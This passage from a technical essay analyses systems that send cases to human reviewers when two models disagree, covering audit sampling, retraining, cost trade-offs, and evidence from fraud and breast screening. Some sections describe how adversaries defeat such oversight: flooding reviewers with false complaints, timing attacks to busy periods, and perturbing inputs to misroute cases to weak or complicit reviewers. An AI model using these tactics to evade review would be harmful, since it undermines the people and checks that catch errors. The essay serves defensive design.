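People can silence others on social media by flooding the platform with complaints about them. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of false complaints against activists and other government critics. The network mostly used authentic and duplicate accounts. Meta still lists mass reporting among the threats it acts against.

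If a platform counted each complaint as a disagreement with its model, a coordinated group could trigger alerts without fooling any model. Each additional review would also increase the chance of a wrongful removal. If 100 false complaints were each reviewed separately, and reviewers wrongly upheld 3% of them, the target would have a 95% chance of at least one wrongful removal.

### Attacks during busy periods

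Fraud often rises when customers and staff are distracted. Jagtiani and colleagues cite industry reports that phishing related to the stock market rose 150% to 200% above its usual level in January 2021, when small investors drove up the price of GameStop shares. When the trader associated with that episode returned to social media in May 2024, security companies recorded that fraudulent messages and web domains on the same theme increased by more than 300%. Retailers receive 2.5 to 3 times as much automated login traffic in holiday months as in the rest of the year, according to data from the security company Kasada in American Banker's *Bots and gift card theft drive holiday fraud surge*.

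These vendor figures count attempts, not successful frauds or reviewers' alerts. They also don't show that criminals choose times when few reviewers are working. The evidence on low staffing comes from simulations such as PixSim, in which many more alerts expired when shifts didn't follow payment traffic.

A surge can delay reviews for days after it ends. If the platform's alerts doubled for one day, 404 hours of work would arrive for a team that can do 252. The remaining 152 hours would take three more days to clear, because the team has only about 50 spare hours a day. If the alerts had a short hold window, most of those in the backlog would instead receive the default action without review.

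Some institutions are testing monitors that detect periods of public commotion and temporarily tighten checks on high-risk requests, according to Jagtiani and colleagues. Honest customers who make such requests during those periods also face more checks.

### Attacks on learned routing

An adversary can also attack a system that learns which cases to send to which reviewer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that slightly alter a case so that the system assigns it to the wrong decision-maker. An attacker might steer cases to a weak reviewer, or to an accomplice who is paid per case.

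They tested this on a standard set of images in 100 categories, with a model and three simulated experts, one of them deliberately weak. Their defence trains the routing system to keep its preferences among the decision-makers stable when an image changes slightly. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system:

| | Standard routing | Robust routing |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
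| Attack that misroutes cases | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that steers cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Without an attack, the defence lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. On these figures, it raises average accuracy only if the first kind of attack affects more than about 15% of cases, or the second more than about 10%. A bank might accept the lower accuracy at a much lower rate of attack, because a successful fraud can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. The trade-off also depends on the task. Robust routing reduced performance by only half a point in a test of object detection and did not measurably worsen predictions of house prices.

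These results come from learning to defer with simulated experts, not from a disagreement trigger with real reviewers. The attacks search for the change that most disrupts routing, which requires more knowledge of the system than an outside sender would normally have. A fraudster also can't adjust a payment as freely as the researchers adjusted pixels. It is unknown how often anyone attacks a deployed routing system this way.

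### When checks deter

Research on strategic classification studies how people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a model. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add checks and penalties to this theory. In their model, an applicant fakes information if

cost of faking + pΔ < cost of qualifying honestly,

where p is the chance of being caught and Δ is the difference to the applicant between being accepted and being caught. The model assumes that either route is worth taking.

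In their example, misreporting assets costs 0.2, earning a real credential costs 0.6 and Δ is 2. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two costs are equal at 20%, and raising the chance of detection beyond that deters no one else. If checks sometimes flag honest applicants by mistake, checking beyond that point only harms them.

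Frequent checks with mild penalties can deter as much as rare checks with severe ones. In the model, a company prefers severe penalties if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, whereas a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less.

This explains why bans did little at curl. Banned users could open a new account the following week, so they lost almost nothing by being caught. When Δ is near zero, even certain detection barely deters anyone. The theory fits deliberate flooding less well, because a flooder benefits from taking up a reviewer's time even if the reviewer rejects the case.

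### Defences and their costs to honest users

Evidence from deployed systems is missing for most defences against these attacks, so their side effects are easier to identify than their benefits.

A rate limit caps the number of cases each sender can submit. If the platform accepted ten disputed cases per account each day, an attacker would need 100 accounts to generate 1,000 alerts in a day. The limit would do little if accounts were free, and it could block a small business that pays many people at once. Accepting cases only from older accounts makes new accounts less useful to attackers but shuts out honest newcomers.

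A refundable deposit costs careless senders the most, but careful senders lose money too. If a project charged $20 and refunded it for valid reports, someone whose reports were valid 5% of the time would lose an average of $19 per report, and someone whose reports were valid half the time would lose $10. Stenberg decided against charging because it would deter some people with real findings and because international payments and refunds would create more work. He preferred to drop the reward, although he expected that to discourage some skilled researchers.

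A bank can impose a delay instead of a fee. Jagtiani and colleagues expect that legitimate high-value payments that once cleared in a few minutes may take 15 to 20 minutes to verify. Mastercard warns that responding too aggressively to card testing makes banks replace more cards and adds friction for customers.

Grouping near-duplicates reduces the time reviewers spend on a flood of cases. If the platform could sort 1,000 similar cases into 50 groups and review one case from each, the work would fall from 50 hours to 2.5. Grouping would also stop a hundred complaints about one post from creating a hundred chances of a wrongful removal. Duplicates already slow responses in bug bounties, according to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025). But when cases are grouped, one mistaken verdict applies to the whole group, and an honest case that resembles the flood may be refused without anyone having read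 it.

Reviewing the cases with the largest possible losses first protects the most money during a flood. Ordering by risk also recovered much of the lost coverage in the simulation with the overloaded auditor. However, customers with small payments may wait longest, and adversaries can exploit the ordering. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models alert priority as a game in which attackers respond to the policy by choosing different violations. For example, if a bank never had time to review payments below $500, criminals could send several payments under that amount instead of one larger one.

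Choosing some cases for review at random means that no type of case is always safe for an attacker. However, it delays some honest customers whose payments aren't suspicious, and these reviews usually find less than reviews of high-risk cases. Keeping the checks secret may not help. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that people respond to how likely they think detection is, so a hidden check deters less if they underestimate that chance.

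Using more varied models makes it harder to find a case that all of them miss, but it can also create more work. On the invented platform, equally accurate models with independent errors would raise nearly 50% more alerts, mostly on harmless cases, so more of its honest users would have to wait. Changing models unpredictably could also give two people with identical cases different results.

Finally, an organisation can reveal less when it refuses or delays a case, for instance by giving the same message whichever model objected. But an honest user then can't tell what to correct or whether to appeal. The law may also limit this defence. British banks that use the longer delay for suspicious payments must normally tell the customer why, even though that customer may be the fraudster.

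## Learning from reviewed cases and auditing the rest

Reviewers' verdicts can be used to measure and retrain the models, but the reviewed cases are not typical. On the invented platform, reviewers see 4,040 cases a day, and exactly one of the two models is wrong on each. Each model is therefore right on only half of the reviewed cases, compared with 96.9% of all cases.

The verdicts can still show which model is better. Suppose that each day accurate reviewers side with the first model on 2,500 alerts and with the second on 1,540. The second model then makes 960 more errors a day than the first. But the first could be making 1,540 errors a day or 15,000, depending on how often both models are wrong on the same alert.

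### Missing labels

A label is the recorded right answer for a case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of why fraud teams lack labels for most of their cases. In its example, a model handles most online purchases and analysts see only the small share, perhaps 5%, on which the model is least confident. Reviewing only the cases on which models disagree leaves a similar gap. The unlabeled cases differ from the labeled ones, so a team can't safely infer the missing labels by extrapolation.

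A case's true outcome can be missing, as well as the reviewer's opinion. A shop discovers that a purchase was fraudulent only if it accepts the purchase. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the shop eventually learns whether the payments a model passes were honest or fraudulent, but nobody verifies the ones the model flags as fraud.

Treating automatic blocks as confirmed cases would add many wrong labels to the training data. The hypothetical platform blocks 1,850 cases a day because both models flag them, and its reviewers confirm another 100 as harmful. If it labelled all 1,950 as harmful, 1,000 of those labels would be wrong.

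Later work has solved parts of the problem. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a learning-to-defer method that needs only one analyst's decision per training case, rather than one from every analyst. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, it still trains on cases whose true answer is known.

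*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that gets labels only from the cases it sends to a person. One model answers each question 20 times, and the system learns how accurate the most common answer is at each level of agreement. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions at some level, but an expert checks the first three and finds the model's answers all correct, which has a 22% chance. If the system takes this record at face value, it stops sending such questions to the expert and gets no more labels that could correct its estimate.

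In simulations with an expert who was always right, versions that relied on the average accuracy so far did worse in the runs where they sent the expert fewer questions. On one set of mathematics problems, the extra cost over 100,000 questions ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs, counting each wrong answer as 1. The remedy is to use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until enough labels have accumulated. On medical questions, this reduced the average extra cost from 2,237 to 100 for the larger of two models.

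Caution about disputed cases doesn't help with errors where all the answers agree, which were common on those medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

The direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) proposes this for groups, such as loan applicants, that never enter a model's training data because the model persistently rejects them. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends it for evaluating the current model and training the next one. Random decisions can be expensive. If the invented bank released a random 1% of the payments that both models flag, it would learn the outcome of about 80 payments a month, but about 21 of them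 would be frauds.

When such an experiment would be unethical, experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose potential for recovery is unknown because of decisions about their treatment. It evaluates the model separately on patients with known outcomes and on those with only expert estimates. A bank could similarly ask analysts to judge a sample of blocked payments, but their judgements would be opinions, not proof of fraud.

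### Retraining on the same verdicts

If an organisation retrains both models on its reviewers' verdicts, the models may learn the same answers to the cases they used to disagree on. Suppose the platform's reviewers are always right and both models learn from them perfectly. Each model's errors fall from 3,070 a day to the 1,050 that both already made. Alerts stop, and the platform saves 202 hours of review a day while still making the same 1,050 errors. But it can no longer use disagreements to detect new errors.

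Reviewers' mistakes make this worse. If they miss 20 of the 100 harmful alerts and wrongly block 118 harmless ones, both models can learn from 138 wrong verdicts. The models may then repeat those mistakes on similar cases without raising an alert.

Experiments support parts of this account. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained groups of models on credit and census records, using either the same people's records for every model in a group or different people's records for each. Models that shared training data generally made errors on the same individuals more often, even though error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements. There were exceptions, and the difference in shared errors shrank as the training sets grew. Each model in a group also predicted something different, such as employment or health insurance, whereas the models in a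 disagreement trigger all answer the same question.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically how a gap in shared data can cause a joint failure. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that n random training cases include none of its members is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A group that makes up one in 10,000 cases would be absent from a random sample of 10,000 cases 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample could fail on the group. If cases go to reviewers only when the models disagree, the absence is systematic, because reviewers never label a kind of case on which the models always agree, however many cases arrive.

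Evidence is mixed on whether models converge as they train. In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017), two classifiers labelled cases for each other, and their disagreement rose at first, then fell as they grew more alike. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that two networks trained on handwritten digits also converged when they chose training examples for each other. But networks that learned only from examples on which they disagreed often did not converge. Retraining only on disputed cases might therefore slow convergence, although Yu and colleagues found that this method alone handled wrong labels poorly.

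Models can also grow more alike without sharing reviewers. Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that better models tend to make more similar mistakes.

None of these studies followed a working review system through repeated retraining on its reviewers' verdicts. Experiments have measured the overlap caused by shared data, but it is an inference that alerts fall while errors the models agree on remain.

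An organisation could track how many errors its models share by running each new version on a fixed set of labelled cases. To reduce shared errors, it could train each model on a different half of the verdicts, though each would then learn from fewer of them. In the theory of Cohen and colleagues, two models that each have a 10% chance of failing a case would both fail it 1% of the time if they trained on independent samples.

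### How large an audit sample must be

On the platform, the models agree on 95,960 cases a day and are wrong on 1,050 of them, or 1.1%. A random audit of 1,000 agreed cases would contain about 11 errors on average. About ten of those would be harmless cases that the platform had blocked, so the platform would learn a lot about wrongful blocks and almost nothing about missed harm.

Only 50 of the 94,110 cases that neither model flags are harmful, or about one in 1,900. A sample of 1,000 of these cases has a 59% chance of containing none. A simple rule gives the most that such a clean result can prove. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

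p ≈ 3 / n.

With zero errors in 1,000 cases, the platform can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3%. There could still be up to 282 missed harmful cases a day, almost six times the true number.

Estimating the number of misses takes far more work than setting an upper limit. To get within about 50% of the true rate, the platform would need to review about 29,000 cases, enough to include roughly 15 misses. At three minutes each, that is 1,450 hours, as much time as a week of ordinary alerts takes. The platform could spread the work over several months, but would then be slower to detect changes in the rate.

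Breast screening services use follow-up to discover many cancers that both the reader and the AI missed. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, 371 cancers were found after the original screening, and neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged 247 of them. Some of those 247 may not have been visible at the time, and the service had to wait up to 39 months for the follow-up results.

### Sampling where errors are likely

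A stratified sample divides cases into groups and draws a set number from each. The platform could spend five hours reviewing 100 of the cases that both models flag. Since 54% of those blocks are wrong, this would measure the error rate to within about 10 percentage points.

Auditors can also use model scores to choose which unflagged cases to sample. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed harmful cases are among the 4,710 unflagged cases with the highest scores, and the other ten are among the remaining 89,400. An audit of 800 cases from the first group and 200 from the second would find about seven misses on average, while a simple random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would find about 0.5.

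The platform must then weight the results, because each audited case in the high-scoring group represents about six cases, while each one in the low-scoring group represents 447. Finding no errors in the 200 low-scoring cases would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%, or about 1,340 missed cases a day. Stratifying improves the estimate if the scores are informative, but it gives a much weaker guarantee about cases where both models are confident.

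Models sometimes make the same confident error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLMs judged 84 cases that another model had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, combine predictions with random audits in a way that remains valid when the predictions are poor. Applied to agreed errors, their estimate is the average over all agreed cases of

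m + (R / φ)(y − m).

Here m is the predicted chance that the case is an error, and φ is the chance of auditing it. R is 1 if a reviewer audited the case and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the audit found an error. Dividing by φ lets each audited case also represent similar cases that nobody checked. The method requires every case to have a known chance of audit above zero, and it assumes the auditor is right.

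Adding more models is a poor substitute for these audits. Statistical methods can estimate accuracy from the agreement among three judges alone when their errors are independent. When Ameur and colleagues made simulated judges' errors more dependent, the estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Auditing a random 10% of cases kept that average error below one point.

### Seeded cases as a measurement

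Besides keeping reviewers attentive, seeded test cases can measure how often the system misses a particular kind of target. If the platform ran 300 known harmful cases through its two models and both missed the same 15, it would estimate a joint miss rate of 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. This uses no reviewer time, whereas a comparable random audit takes hundreds of hours because harmful cases are rare.

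Seeding the review queue with cases known to be harmful also tests the reviewers. If they caught 80 of 100 of these, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. They could be less accurate on the day's own alerts if the seeded cases were easier.

The main weakness of testing a system with seeded cases is that they come from known frauds. Most of these are known because somebody caught them, so the test can make the system look better than it is. The test also contains no undiscovered frauds. Seeded cases can't show how common harmful cases are, so an organisation still needs a random audit.

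### Testing a threshold before deployment: READY

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs before deployment. The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An answer went to review if the agent's stated confidence was below a threshold.

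They used half the cases to choose the threshold that required the least review while keeping estimated accuracy at least five percentage points above the target. They then froze it and applied it to the other half. A system qualified only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound on its accuracy reached the target. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is their accuracy, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%, and did not observe any reviews. The table shows six of the systems at a target of 76%:

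| System | Accuracy without review | Sent to review | Accuracy with review | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 83.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro had to send every case to a person to do so. The other 14 sent between 21% and 68% of cases. GLM-5.2 failed because its lower limit fell short of the target, although its estimate barely exceeded it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well.

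The five-point margin mattered because a threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases often fails on the next. Across all the targets tested, 95% of thresholds qualified with the margin and 46% without it. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review, largely because reviewers were assumed to be only 90% accurate.

An organisation could test a disagreement trigger in the same way, but 375 cases are too few to measure rare harms. Even finding no errors in them would only put the error rate below 0.8%. Overall accuracy is also a poor target when harmful cases are rare. The invented platform would be 99% accurate if it let everything through, compared with 98.95% if it used two models and perfect reviewers. Such a platform would need a separate limit on serious losses, which READY allows.

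### What to watch after a change

A new model, scanner or group of customers can change the errors without changing the number of alerts. The table shows three such changes on the invented platform:

| Change | Alerts | Yield | Cases both models flag | Harmful cases both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,040 | 2.5% | 1,850 | 50 |
| Familiar harms become twice as common | 4,100 | 4.9% | 2,690 | 100 |
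| 100 cases of a new harm that neither model flags | 4,040 | 2.5% | 1,850 | 150 |
| Both models wrongly flag 2,000 more harmless cases | 4,040 | 2.5% | 3,850 | 50 |

The platform would notice the doubling of familiar harms from a change in its yield, and the wrongful flags from a change in the number of cases that both models flag. Only an audit or outside complaints would reveal the new harm, and a small audit would probably be slow. If the platform audited 1,000 unflagged cases a month and investigated whenever it found three misses, this tripling of missed harm would trigger an investigation in only about one month in five.

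Each model's own flag rate is also worth tracking, separately for each site, machine and type of customer. But a flag rate, like the one that rose unexpectedly in GEMINI, can't show whether the cases or the model changed. A common correction estimates the base rate as

(flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Each of the platform's models has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% and flags 3.87% of cases, so the formula correctly estimates that 1% of cases are harmful. If a model's sensitivity dropped to 70% and nobody noticed, it would flag 3.67% of cases, and the formula would give 0.77%. The platform would conclude that harm had fallen by almost a quarter when the model was missing more of it.

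An AI judge's sensitivity can depend heavily on the mix of cases. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded the work of web-browsing agents. One judge recognised 84% of successes among the shortest third of tasks but only 18% among the longest. The other two each fell from about 88%, one to 36% and the other to 48%. An organisation whose cases become longer or harder therefore can't rely on accuracy figures measured on its old mix.

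Running the old and new models on the same labelled cases shows whether the model has changed. After a change of equipment or customers, the organisation needs to label new cases, because the old test set doesn't contain the new kinds of case. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any material change to the agent or the cases, and a new set of unseen cases if anyone adjusts the threshold after seeing the results.

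Checking an audit every day also makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval less reliable, because it is designed for a single check. Ameur and colleagues simulated checking the interval after each of 3,000 cases, and it contained the true value at every check in only 54% of runs. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but its intervals were wider. This method also assumes that the true rate stays constant, so an organisation should start a new calculation after changing a model.

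## What the whole system costs and how to set the trigger

A platform can settle disagreements between its models without reviewers by blocking every disputed case or allowing every one. Review is worth paying for only if it improves on both of these free rules by more than it costs.

### What reviewers add

The invented platform handles 100,000 cases a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Its two models disagree on 4,040 cases, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose that of these 4,040, its reviewers block 70% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones.

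| Rule | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one model alone | 900 | 2,970 |
| Block only if both models flag | 850 | 1,000 |
| Block if either model flags | 950 | 4,940 |
| Review the disputed cases | 920 | 1,197 |

At an assumed $30 an hour, the 202 hours of review cost $6,060 a day. Compared with blocking only when both models flag a case, review produces 70 more catches, at about $87 each, and 197 more wrongful blocks. If the platform keeps reviewers busy only 80% of the time to avoid long waits, it pays for about 252 hours a day, and each extra catch costs about $108.

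The price is very different when the comparison is with one model alone. Against that baseline, the reviewers add only 20 catches, and most of the benefit is 1,773 fewer wrongful blocks.

If reviewers catch a share s of the harmful alerts, the platform blocks 850 + 100s harmful cases. That equals the single model's 900 when s is 50%. At 40%, the platform would block 890, ten fewer than the single model, despite paying for a second model and 202 hours of review. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a platform whose alerts are 97.5% harmless can't assume its reviewers will catch half of the harmful ones. Even if they catch fewer, the platform would block far fewer harmless cases than the single model does, so the comparison depends on what each kind of error costs.

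### The cost function

The daily cost of the arrangement has six parts:

total cost = extra models + reviewers' time + delay + errors on disputed cases + agreed errors + audits.

The next table fills these in with assumed prices. The second model costs a tenth of a cent per case, and holding a harmless case for review costs its sender 10 cents. A missed harmful case costs $200 and a wrongful block $5. Under every rule, the platform also audits 100 random cases a day at $1.50 each, the price of a three-minute review.

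| Daily cost | One model | Both must flag | Either flags | Disputes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | – | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Reviewers' time | – | – | – | $6,060 |
| Delay | – | – | – | $394 |
| Errors on disputed cases | $19,850 | $20,000 | $19,700 | $6,985 |
| Agreed errors | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Audits | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Total | $35,000 | $35,250 | $34,950 | $28,689 |

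Review saves about $6,300 a day here, but these prices suit it unusually well. The three automatic rules cost almost the same, so neither blocking nor releasing the disputed cases is clearly right, which is when a reviewer's opinion is most useful. With the other prices unchanged, review is the cheapest of the four rules only when a missed harmful case costs between about $106 and $409, or roughly 20 to 80 times as much as a wrongful block. If a miss cost $20, the platform would do better to block only when both models flag, and at $1,000 it would do better to block whenever either does.

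Errors that the models agree on cost $15,000, more than half of the total cost of the reviewed system. Only better or less similar models can reduce that cost, and the $150 audit is the only item in the table that measures it.

The second model costs a tenth of a cent per case. If it cost more than about 6.4 cents, it would cancel the whole saving compared with using one model alone. That limit could matter for a platform that has several language models, or several copies of one, read every post.

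The delay item applies if the platform holds disputed cases during review. If the platform released them instead, this item would be the harm they did before the review ended.

### Which disputes to review

The same costs give a rule for a single case. Let p be the chance that it is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a wrongful block. Without review, the platform takes the cheaper automatic action, so

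loss without review = the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F.

Reviewers who catch a share s of harmful cases and wrongly block a share f of harmless ones leave

loss after review = p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF.

The platform should review the case if

loss without review − loss after review > r + v.

Here r is the cost of the review, including delay, and v is the value of the reviewer's slot, which is the net saving from the best case this one displaces. The value of v is close to zero when reviewers have time to spare, but it can be larger than r when the queue is full.

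For the platform's average dispute, p is 2.5%. The expected loss is $4.95 if the case is let through and $4.88 if it is blocked. Review reduces the expected loss to $1.73, which is $3.15 less than blocking, and costs $1.60.

When slots are free, review is worthwhile only if p is between about 1.3% and 4.9%. The platform should release cases below that range and block cases above it. If a slot is worth $1, the range narrows to between 2.0% and 3.3%.

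The upper limit exists because reviewers make mistakes. Both models flag 1,850 cases, of which 1,000 are wrongful blocks and 850 are harmful. Reviewers would correct 950 of the wrongful blocks, saving $4,750, but they would also release 255 of the harmful cases, at a cost of $51,000.

A plain disagreement trigger treats every dispute alike. Suppose the platform uses the models' scores to divide its 4,040 alerts into three groups:

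| Scores | Alerts | Harmful | Cost if all blocked | Cost if all released | Cost if all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 60 | $4,700 | $12,000 | $5,429 |
| Middle | 1,540 | 35 | $7,525 | $7,000 | $4,937 |
| Low | 1,500 | 5 | $7,475 | $1,000 | $3,073 |

The cheapest plan is to block the high group, review the middle one and release the low one. It costs $10,637, compared with $13,439 for reviewing everything, and takes 77 hours of review instead of 202. The platform would also catch about 14 more harmful cases, because reviewers would no longer release any from the high group, but it would wrongly block about 800 more harmless ones.

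To find such a plan, an organisation needs an estimate of p for each group, which it can get from past verdicts and audits. It can then rank the groups by net saving per review and work down the list until further reviews would bring no net saving or the reviewers run out of time.

The costs should also vary with the case. At a 2.5% chance of fraud, releasing a disputed $50 payment has an expected loss of $1.25, which is less than a review costs. If both kinds of error cost more on larger payments, the saving from review grows with the amount while the cost of the review stays the same.

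### Reading time in breast screening

The best published figures for a disagreement trigger cover staff time only. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the companion to Warren and colleagues' study, used historical records from five NHS services to calculate what would happen if AI replaced the second reader:

| | Two human readers | AI as second reader | Change |
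|---|---|---|---|
| Readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, in single-reading equivalents | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The total counts each arbitration as five ordinary readings. That ratio comes from Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005), who reported 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single reading. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact ratio. The saving would still be 21% if each arbitration counted as ten readings, and it would disappear only at about 25 readings.

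The same arithmetic can account for pay. If an arbitrator's hour costs twice as much as a reader's, an arbitration costs as much as ten readings, and the saving in money is 21%. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the extra work can fall on the staff who are hardest to replace. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028. The value of an arbitrator's slot in the review rule may therefore be far higher than the arbitrator's wage.

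The team running the AI set limits instead. For the live test, the team chose thresholds to keep the AI's flag rate at most two percentage points above the first reader's and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the human-only rate. Such limits are easier to agree on than the price of a missed cancer, but the arbitration limit still implies a price, and it doesn't show whether the last arbitrations it allows are worth having.

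In the calculation, cancer detection also rose by 18% to 20%, but nobody arbitrated the simulated disagreements. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate, most of the AI's extra early detections disappeared. The calculation leaves out the cost of follow-up clinics and tests for recalled women, which only a trial that changes their care could measure. It also leaves out the cost of preparing services to use AI. Eight of the nine services interviewed still used paper to move cases between readers, and the national screening software couldn't record an AI result automatically.

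### A trial that used a risk score

A Swedish randomised trial, MASAI, saved almost as many readings without using disagreement as the trigger. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid the marks until the radiologist chose to show them at the end of the reading. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

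| | AI-supported | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |

In live care, readings fell by 44.2%, while 83 more women were recalled and 76 more cancers were detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that over two years of follow-up, cancers surfaced between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which met the trial's test for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

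The 44.2% excludes time spent in meetings, so the comparable NHS figure is the 46.4% fall in readings before arbitration, not the 32.1% fall in total time. The two designs also differ in which cases get extra human work. In the NHS design, a person reads every mammogram once, and people do further work whenever that person and the AI disagree, including on many cases with little chance of cancer. In MASAI, the extra reading goes to the 10% of women at highest risk, whatever the first radiologist thinks. The number of second readings is therefore known in advance, and a change in how readers behave can't overwhelm the service with disputes.

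The trial can't show that the score was a better trigger, because radiologists in the intervention group could also see the AI's marks, which may have produced much of the extra detection. The closest comparison for replacing one reader with AI is ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, in which an AI and one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists. MASAI's ratio was 1.29. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives both figures but advises against combining them because the trials asked different questions.

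### Assigning alerts to analysts

So far the calculation has treated reviewers as interchangeable. In fraud teams, analysts differ in skill and in how many cases they can take, so an organisation also has to decide who reviews what. DeCCaF, a learning-to-defer method that Alves and colleagues tested on simulated fraud analysts, makes these assignments. A classifier estimates the chance that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent. Another model, trained on past decisions, estimates the chance that each analyst would judge that application correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once to get as many decisions right as possible within each analyst's limit.

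Assigning cases in batches matters because the same analyst may be the best choice for every case. A system that assigned cases one at a time would fill that analyst's day with cases that others could have handled.

The alerts came from a single model's score, and the trigger flagged either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 alerts, counted in missed frauds, when wrongly rejecting a customer costs about an eighteenth as much as missing a fraud:

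| Who decides | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier decides every alert | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Nine analysts and the classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| The same ten, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Bringing in the analysts at random cut the cost of errors by about 13% compared with the classifier alone, and assigning them well cut it by a further 15% and 9%. Better assignment can therefore save about as much as the review itself, without extra hours. The advantage disappeared in one of the six scenarios tested, where wrongful rejections cost almost nothing and the system couldn't predict which analysts would be right.

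These costs exclude wages. The test also gave each analyst and the classifier about a tenth of the alerts, so it shows how to use a fixed team but not how large the team should be. Alves and colleagues point out that an excellent analyst who receives all the hardest cases will appear to get worse, so they suggest also giving each analyst some cases at random to compare performance fairly.

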